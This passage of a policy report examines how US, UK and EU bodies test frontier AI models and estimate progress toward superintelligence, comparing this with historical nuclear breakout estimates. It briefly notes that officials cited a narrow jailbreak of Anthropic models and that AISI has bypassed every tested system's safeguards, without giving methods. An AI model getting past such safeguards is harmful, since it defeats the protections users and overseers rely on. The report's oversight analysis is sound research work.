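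Redacting only the details of the method would lose much less information than redacting the evidence of its effect. An assessor could report that research had sped up, give a range for the speedup and explain how much the estimate depended on each kind of evidence, without describing the company's technique. Congress could receive the full version in a classified annex, much as OpenAI's board committee will receive the full version of Transluce's report. Someone other than the company should decide whether a redaction is justified, because a company can easily mistake an embarrassing fact for a sensitive one.

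Sharing a model's weights is more dangerous than sharing records, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the company's monitoring, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Every additional organization that holds a copy gives thieves another target. Attackers already target assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

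An agency can reduce this risk by sending its staff to where the weights are stored. They could run and retrain the model on the company's computers, in a secure room, and leave with only their results. The company would control these computers, so the agency would need to confirm that it was testing the right model. It could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model that the company's researchers use.

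An agency also needs controls on the assessors themselves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A government could also require assessors to hold security clearances and to observe a waiting period before joining a rival company. Such controls mean that fewer colleagues can check an assessor's work and fewer experts will want the job.

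An agency can learn a lot about the pace of progress without holding a model's weights. METR based its estimate for Anthropic on benchmark scores, internal data and interviews. A thief who took those records might learn how the company works, but would not have a copy of the model.

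## The record of government testing bodies

Governments have tested frontier models since 2023, so there is a record of how much officials get to see and what happens to their findings. The main testing bodies are a small center in the US Commerce Department, the UK's AISI and the European Union's AI Office. None appears to have published an estimate of how far AI is from general or superhuman capability.

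### The US center

The American body has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the September 2026 order that renamed AI.

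The center did not take on the job of measuring progress toward superintelligence when it was renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and nobody can demonstrate the risks of a system that doesn't exist yet. But its duties include assessing the capabilities of American and foreign systems and the state of international competition, so its staff could probably study the pace of progress without a new law. Its commercial role is to serve as the AI industry's main contact in the government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

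On May 5, 2026, the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. This is much better access than the public has, but the announcement mentions only models and joint research, not the compute accounts or research logs that would show how fast a company is progressing.

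A month later, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its work (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

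The pause was not complete, since in July the center finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and published an assessment of another, Kimi K3, with AISI. But Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in August that the center's recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration's AI Action Plan had told it to study. Kimi K3 is still the newest model evaluation in a December list of news from NIST, although the list shows that the center continues to publish guidance on testing models. This includes a draft on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives people, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

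Its leadership was also unstable, with three heads between April and July 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the center. People attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head in addition to his full-time job at NIST (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

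In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

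ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting is harder to oversee because no document shows who may change a finding. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, but said the president had set up his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

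### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the pause on June 2, 2026. It gives the central role in testing to agencies other than NIST. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified set of benchmarks for AI's hacking ability within 60 days. They had to consult NIST, but it doesn't lead any of this work.

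The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory license.

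Thirty days is enough time for many cyber tests; by comparison, METR's time-horizon measurements usually take one or two weeks. But the order covers only hacking. A model that could do most of an AI company's research but was mediocre at breaking into networks might never qualify, even though it would matter more to an estimate of how close AI is to superintelligence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that a major developer could decline to take part, that the threshold could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find a danger. The order provided no new money and left it unclear which organizations would build the benchmarks.

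The main criticism concerns the NSA's director, who makes the final decision on which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order requires several agencies to develop the benchmarks together and the director to consult other officials, but they all work for the same president and may all rely on the same classified test. If that test measures hacking ability poorly, consulting more officials won't reveal the problem.

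The NSA may also have a stake in the result. It spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order called for making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. An agency that wants to use a model is not an ideal judge of whether the model is too dangerous to release, although the NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone else.

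### How voluntary the system is

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models worldwide within hours. Eighteen days of private negotiation followed.

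Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a limited way around the models' safeguards. People outside the government could not judge whether that justified the order. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a jailbreak alone would not distinguish these models from others.

The government's testers seem to have had little influence on the suspension. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and that the center appears to have tested it days beforehand, but that the decision emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No one in the government or at the companies is legally required to follow the center's advice. A careful estimate of how close AI is to superintelligence could have as little influence if it came from an office that decision-makers are free to ignore.

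The episode also affects how voluntary the other arrangements are. A company that has watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight has a strong reason to hand over its next model when officials ask. The government may therefore get better access than the wording of its agreements suggests. But companies may also become more careful about what they tell officials if they suspect that a test result could lead to an order they can't challenge in public.

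### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, CBS News (2026) reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. It soon received 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria invite corruption, abuse of power, and mistakes that openness would have prevented.

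The two sides agreed that month on producing documents. But around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore still doesn't know whether any model has met the government's criteria for special treatment.

On September 29, the administration and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies promise to police themselves. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. On December 3, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies at the meeting as Anthropic, Google,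 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that reviews by the companies' boards are also due in January.

The companies will thus choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors would presumably apply. In November the AP found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The accord could still help an agency, because an outside auditor who can inspect a company's controls may notice a model the company hasn't disclosed. But checking that safeguards work doesn't measure how capable a model is, and the published deadlines don't include measuring capability.

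### The UK institute

Like the American center, AISI is part of a government department and depends on companies' cooperation, since it has no regulatory powers. But it has published far more. Its public work in 2026 included tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, both among the world's most capable models at the time. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American center found. The American center may have given its findings to the companies privately, so the absence of its findings from these reports is better evidence of what it can say in public than of how good its tests are.

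The institute also has more influence at home. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

These connections help AISI get heard, but they don't make it independent. A prime minister who wanted a reassuring report could pressure it much as a president could pressure CAISSI. AISI may have a better record largely because ministers have been content to let it publish, and a future government could change that without passing a law.

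### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that can compel companies to cooperate. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on promoting AI, funding robotics or coordinating policy. It turned to outside contractors for much of its technical testing, with a tender worth about €9 million.

The EU AI Office's best-known publications are rules for developers, including the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025. The code requires every company that signs it to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies report their findings to the AI Office, and much of what they report stays confidential.

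One provision of the code comes close to what American legislators want. It requires companies to define risk levels for their models and estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The AI Office can therefore collect dated forecasts from the people who know the most about coming models and later compare them with what happened.

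Each company defines its own levels, so two companies' forecasts may not be comparable, and none of the levels corresponds to superintelligence. A company that expected trouble from a regulator might also forecast a late date. Still, if a company forecast that it would reach a level in three years and reached it in nine months, the office would have an early sign that progress was faster than expected.

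| | US center (CAISSI) | UK institute (AISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Testing for national security risks, and serving as industry's contact | Research on and testing for severe risks | Enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation | Legal power to demand it |
| Published model assessments in 2026 | Mostly Chinese models | American and Chinese models | Mainly rules and guidance instead |
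| Statement on AGI | None found in its mission or recent assessments | Plausible "in the coming years", but not a forecast | Collects companies' forecasts of risk levels |

### Money, staff and pay

The AP puts the American center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 and says AISI has almost six times as much. The two accounts are compatible because the center has $10 million from Congress plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times the center's staff.

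Several proposals would bring the American center to about the British level or higher. One calls for $84 million and 184 staff. A draft bill in the House, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would permanently establish the center in law and authorize $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed when a committee considered the bill in June.

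| Budget | Millions of dollars | Compared with the center's $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| US center, without the loan | 10 | 0.7 times |
| US center, with the loan | 15 | |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 | 1.3 times |
| UK institute (implied) | 80 to 90 | 5 to 6 times |
| Proposal for 184 staff | 84 | 5.6 times |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 100 | 6.7 times |

The proposal for 184 staff comes to about $457,000 a person, which would have to cover computing and offices as well as salaries. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 33 people. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to study the pace of progress at Anthropic. Doing the same continuously at six companies would take 15 of the 33 people, leaving 18 for all other work, including testing models for dangerous biological capabilities and writing reports for Congress.

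Funding alone would not fill the posts, because leading AI companies often pay researchers several times what governments offer. Most US federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, and AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that one Pentagon AI office had filled only three of its ten posts. The Pentagon's committee on AGI, which must report by January 31, has no staff of its own and would have to borrow people from offices like that one.

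Some experts accept lower pay because they want to do public service or see models early. The American center has attracted good people, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. But most of the experts it needs have worked at a few companies, and Burns's removal suggested that having worked at the wrong one could end a government career within a week. If candidates from Anthropic stay away for that reason, the center loses people who have worked inside one of the leading companies.

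Testing also requires computing power. British officials can use Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,400 AI chips. That is about a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and academic researchers share the machine. It is ample for running tests and modest further training, but not for repeating a company's largest experiments. American lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department, and the Department of Energy would be a natural candidate because it has supercomputers and experience with national security work.

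### The distances they have stated

The American center has measured how far one existing model trails another. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. AISI has made similar estimates of how far downloadable models trail closed ones.

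The center combines results from many hacking benchmarks using a statistical method like the one behind Epoch AI's index. NIST explains that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the stronger model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points behind has odds of one to ten, or a 9% chance. The center based its score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and warned in the published assessment that this made the score less certain than those of other models.

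The center can express a gap in months because the American model has a release date. Superintelligence has no release date or score, so extending the American trend line would not show how far away it is. The official methods are good at showing who is ahead, which matters to governments competing with China, but they do not measure the distance to superintelligence.

### What secrecy protects

Secrecy stops criminals from learning the details of attacks and keeps test questions out of training data. Even the threshold may be worth hiding, because a company could tune a model to score just below a threshold it knew.

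These reasons don't apply to everything the government has withheld. A criminal gains little from knowing which agencies review a model, how many attempts the testers allow, how they treat cheating or who may overrule them. The AP contrasts AI testing with car testing, in which federal officials crash new cars into walls and publish the results. Car buyers can also compare those results with what happens on the road, whereas a wrong conclusion from a secret AI test could go unnoticed for years.

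The center published detailed results on Chinese models but held back reports on American ones, which suggests that security was not its only reason for withholding them. A description of how far Kimi K3 got through a simulated attack is no safer to publish than the same description of an American model. One explanation is that companies shared their American models under confidentiality agreements, while anyone can download the weights of a model like GLM-5.2. Another is that officials are more willing to publicize the weaknesses of a rival's products. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

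Secrecy can also weaken security. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Weaknesses in those systems may last longer if fewer outsiders can examine them.

An agency could keep a test secret and still prove that it hadn't changed the rules. Before testing a model, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a file containing the tasks, scoring method and threshold, without revealing the file's contents. A year later, cleared auditors could open the file, check that it matched the fingerprint and report whether the agency had followed those rules. This would catch an official who quietly raised the threshold after seeing a favored company's score, but not one who chose a bad test to begin with.

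### Dependence on companies and politicians

A testing body that relies on voluntary access has reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, so it may soften its wording or avoid asking for records that a company would refuse to provide. There is no evidence that CAISI or AISI has falsified a result to please a developer, and AISI has repeatedly reported misbehavior in models from cooperating companies. Information the testers never see is more likely than falsification to distort their findings.

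Suppose five companies share their best models and the most capable has a time horizon of 40 hours, while a sixth company withholds a model with a horizon of 80 hours. Even if every result in the government's report were correct, its estimate of the frontier would be one doubling too low, or 3.6 months of progress at the recent rate. The company with the largest lead may also have the most to hide, so the error would tend to make superintelligence look further away.

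OpenAI, a company that the American center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI might want competent oversight, or it might prefer a friendly technical office to a regulator that can fine it. Either motive would explain the request, so the request isn't much evidence about how tough the center is.

Elected leaders can also distort an assessment by choosing who runs the testing body, what it studies and which findings reach the public. Some critics told the AP that political pressure could change or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The June suspension gives the second view some support, because the center was then well away from the White House and had little influence.

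An office can have influence over a decision without independence in its assessments, and vice versa. A president's adviser needs to be present when decisions are made, while the person who estimates how close AI is to superintelligence needs to be able to give an unwelcome answer and keep the job. Congress could separate the two roles by leaving policy advice to the White House and giving the estimate to someone the White House can't dismiss.

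### Remedies

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's tests. These centers do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure buildings and cleared experts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision. Using these centers would remove much of the companies' influence but little of the government's, since the Defense Department pays the centers and could give its next contract to one that disagreed with it less.

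For audits that companies arrange themselves, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors. It argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their next job depends on pleasing the client, and a clearinghouse that assigned auditors would weaken that reason. The Great American AI Act would have the American center license such auditors, but as drafted it would not require companies to follow their recommendations.

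Staff who disagree with a report should be able to say so in the report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for employees who object to a technical decision, and members of the National Transportation Safety Board can attach dissenting statements to accident reports. Dissent would be particularly useful in an estimate about superintelligence, because experts with the same evidence give dates decades apart. A single consensus date would hide that disagreement from Congress. With a short dissent that identified the disputed assumption, legislators would know where to look for new evidence.

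A fixed term for the head of the agency would help only if the president couldn't end it early. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued, even though the law protected their terms. A congressional office would be safer from a president. The head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. Such an office could study the evidence and report on it, but it couldn't enforce a ban or order a company to stop training, because the Constitution leaves enforcement to the executive branch. It would also need a law giving it access to the classified test results.

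Congress also has a model for scoring forecasts in the Congressional Budget Office, which regularly compares its old economic forecasts with what happened and with forecasts from the White House and private economists. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility does much the same. Both agencies' forecasts are often wrong, but the comparisons show legislators by how much and in which direction.

An AI agency could start building a forecasting record within a year. Suppose it gave 25 events an 80% chance each, such as a model reaching a particular benchmark score by June, and only 15 of them happened. If the events were independent, a well-calibrated agency would see 15 or fewer happen less than 2% of the time, so Congress would have good reason to suspect overconfidence. None of the three testing bodies has a public record of this kind. Until one does, a legislator who receives an official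 estimate about superintelligence will have little basis for judging it except the reputation of the people who wrote it.

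## How governments have estimated distance to a nuclear weapon

Intelligence agencies have far more practice at estimating how close a country is to a nuclear weapon than how close an AI system is to superintelligence. The nuclear work is similar in many ways, since the builders keep their progress secret and legislators have often asked for the estimates. Some of these estimates used arithmetic that outsiders could check. Others were wrong by years, and one became a central argument for a war.

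### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, compared with 0.7% for natural uranium. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU):

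SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 SWU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts about 27 kilograms as enough for a bomb, which takes about 5,200 SWU to produce. Olli Heinonen, who once ran the agency's inspections, rounds the figure to 5,000 in The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

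The breakout time is the work required divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. In early 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges. If each did 1 SWU a year, they would need 5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 of these machines and to a stock of 300 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.67%. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), these limits extended the breakout time to about 12 months, from two or three before the negotiations. Dividing 5,000 by 5,060 gives nearly the same answer, just under a year.

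That division leaves out the permitted stock, which by the formula above represents about 950 SWU of work already done. Subtracting that work shortens the time to less than ten months. But *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) cites production data that put the real output at about 0.8 SWU per machine, which brings the estimate back to 12 months. Modest changes in the assumptions can therefore move the result by several months. The US government reportedly ran centrifuges of the same model to check its own assumptions.

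Enriched uranium shortens the time so much because much of the work needed to reach weapons grade has already been done. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) calls it "stored enrichment work", a phrase from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, because the centrifuges have to remove an enormous quantity of unwanted uranium in the early stages. Iran Watch calculates how long a small site with 1,566 centrifuges would take to produce fuel for five bombs.

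| Starting material | Work needed (SWU) | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 19,464 | 992 days |
| Uranium at up to 5% | 5,987 | 305 days |
| Uranium at up to 60% | 561 | 29 days |

By May 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that turning some of this stock into fuel for one bomb would take 96 separative work units (SWU), a measure of enrichment effort, and that Iran's centrifuges could do about 130 SWU a day. In theory, Iran could have made the fuel in less than a day.

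### What breakout time leaves out

A country with enough weapons-grade uranium gas must still turn the gas into metal, shape it, surround it with explosives that fire together and fit the result to a missile or an aircraft. Former US officials told reporters that this might take Iran about a year. According to a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, Iran could have the uranium in six months but would need about two years to build a bomb.

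Breakout time also doesn't show whether a country intends to build a weapon. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about 12 months to between three and six, yet the State Department judged that Iran was not doing the key work on a weapon. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran was pressuring other governments to lift sanctions.

Negotiators wanted a year because other governments would need time to notice a violation and respond. Heinonen estimates that inspectors would detect an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran tried to hide it, analyzing samples from its sites could take at least two months and confirming the result another month. Inspectors might never find a secret plant. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges would fit in an area twice the size of a hockey rink and could produce enough material for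 one bomb from natural uranium in four months.

### The Soviet bomb, 1949

On July 1, 1949, the CIA circulated an estimate by several agencies that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date after the bomb had been tested, three days before President Truman announced the test.

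*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast for the Soviet bomb back to October 1946, when analysts with very little evidence gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Over the next three years they put more and more weight on 1953, so their forecasts became "more precise but less accurate".

The analysts' main mistake was relying on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium ore. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts decided that the ore figures ruled out such a large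 program. But Soviet miners had been working usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

The analysts also used the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at best, a small reactor like the one the United States had started in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that reactor started, and adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". Steury considers the American timetable a poor guide, because the Soviets had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. But the Soviet test came 32 months after the first Soviet reactor started, almost the same interval as the American one. The estimate was too late because that reactor had started in December 1946, six months before the date the analysts counted from.

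Better intelligence didn't correct the estimate of when the Soviets could build a bomb. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked for a report twice a year, and a State Department official described the July 1949 report in a cover note as the first to support educated guesses with reliable intelligence. The intelligence proved that the Soviets had a large program to make heavy water, which some reactors use. The official reasoned that heavy-water reactors alone could not make enough fuel for a bomb before mid-1951, and added that there were not even rumors of Soviet graphite suitable for the other main type of reactor, although the analysts didn't rule that type out. The Soviets made the plutonium for their first bomb in a graphite reactor.

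Agreement among experts did not prevent error either. British intelligence forecast a bomb by January 1951, mainly because it held the same belief about uranium. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, written in October 1949, attributed the test to the top priority that Soviet leaders had given the program.

### Iraq, 2002

American intelligence underestimated Iraq too. In November 1990, it judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger program than anyone had expected, and analysts became anxious not to miss another.

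In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002), most US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They expected it to have a weapon by the end of the decade, though probably not before 2007 to 2009. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not tried since 1991 to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons. In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry, examined how the agencies had gone wrong.

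The 2002 conclusion depended mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, but the Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were probably for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

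The number of tubes Iraq sought was also evidence against the CIA's view. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from these tubes to produce one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking its first bomb had ever run that many.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story and treated it as further evidence of a nuclear program. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had come to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and that their theory about the tubes had become almost impossible to disprove. An agency worried about a secret superintelligence project could make the same mistake, because a company that hides such a project well can look the same from outside as a company that has nothing to hide.

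Another report claimed that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. The documents behind it referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA recognized them as forgeries as soon as it examined them. The CIA could have obtained copies in October 2002 but had not checked whether they were genuine before President Bush said in a January 2003 speech that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

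The forecast date had a weak basis as well. Since the mid-1990s, agencies had agreed that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but in 1997 they admitted they didn't know whether that period had begun. Five to seven years from 2002 is 2007 to 2009, the dates in the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau declined to give any date for work it did not see happening.

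The commission found no case in which political pressure had led an analyst to change a judgment. But it found that the approaching war and the general belief that Iraq had weapons had made analysts too ready to accept dubious evidence. An Energy Department analyst admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. A senator had also asked for the estimate within three weeks, although such documents normally take several months, and the government's expert committee on nuclear intelligence did not manage to meet about the tubes. The president had appointed the commission, and its mandate did not cover how his administration used the intelligence.

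One part of the estimate was that Iraq could make a weapon within several months to a year if it got enough material from abroad. This prediction depended much less than the rest on guesses about a hidden program. David Kay, who had led the postwar search for weapons, told senators that this timeline was "fairly conservative", according to The Washington Times (2004). Nobody could test the prediction, because Iraq never got the material.

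### Stating confidence and being misread

The agencies changed their methods after 2002. When Congress ordered a new estimate on Iran, they formally reviewed their sources, wrote an annex of alternative explanations and defined words such as "probably". They also separated the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a 50% forecast based on one doubtful source.

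*The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) reproduces the main findings of that National Intelligence Estimate. US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran could have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by late 2009 at the earliest, though this was very unlikely. They judged with the same confidence that it would probably have enough sometime between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this unlikely before 2013, and all the agencies accepted that it might take until after 2015. Congress could see the range of dates, the bureau's dissent and the strength of the evidence.

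The public mostly noticed the opening statement, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. A footnote defined "program" as weapon design and secret enrichment, excluding the enrichment Iran had declared. The declared enrichment was continuing, and how soon Iran could have a bomb depended on how soon it could make enough enriched uranium. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and President Bush said support for new sanctions faded. The agencies had written for officials who knew the subject, but Bush released the main findings within a week of their approval. Treverton advises agencies to assume the public will see their findings. An AI agency that reported "no sign of superintelligence" and defined the term only in a footnote could mislead people in the same way.

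### What an AI assessor would have

Breakout estimates under the 2015 agreement were credible because they had a physical endpoint, a known way to convert inputs into output, and inputs that inspectors had counted. Analysts could also state their assumptions, so a critic could change one and recalculate.

| | Iran, 2015 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Iraq, 2002 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
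| Endpoint | Uranium for one bomb | First bomb | First bomb | Disputed |
| Conversion from inputs | Known | Partly known | Known for centrifuges | Unknown |
| Inspected inputs | Yes, at declared sites | No | Only declared uranium, once a year | Some, mostly with companies' consent |
| Stated uncertainty | Yes, through the assumptions | Earliest and most probable dates | Moderate confidence, with dissents | Up to the agency |

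Even the endpoint used in nuclear estimates is partly a convention. Some experts think a moderately skilled designer could build a bomb slightly weaker than the one dropped on Hiroshima with only seven kilograms of highly enriched uranium, rather than the conventional 27. Anyone can put the lower figure into the formula and get a new breakout time. AI assessors have no comparable formula for recalculating the distance to superintelligence under a different definition.

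A more serious problem is that AI has no stable conversion between compute and capability. Enriching a kilogram of uranium takes as much separative work today as it did in 1945, while the training compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the separative work needed for a bomb had fallen by two-thirds each year, which is near the low end of the estimates for AI, Iran's 12-month breakout time would have shrunk to four months after one year and about six weeks after two, even without new centrifuges.

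Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count centrifuges. But chips, like aluminum tubes, have more than one use, and the same chips can run existing models for customers or train a new one. AI systems also already help to build their successors, while uranium can't help design better centrifuges.

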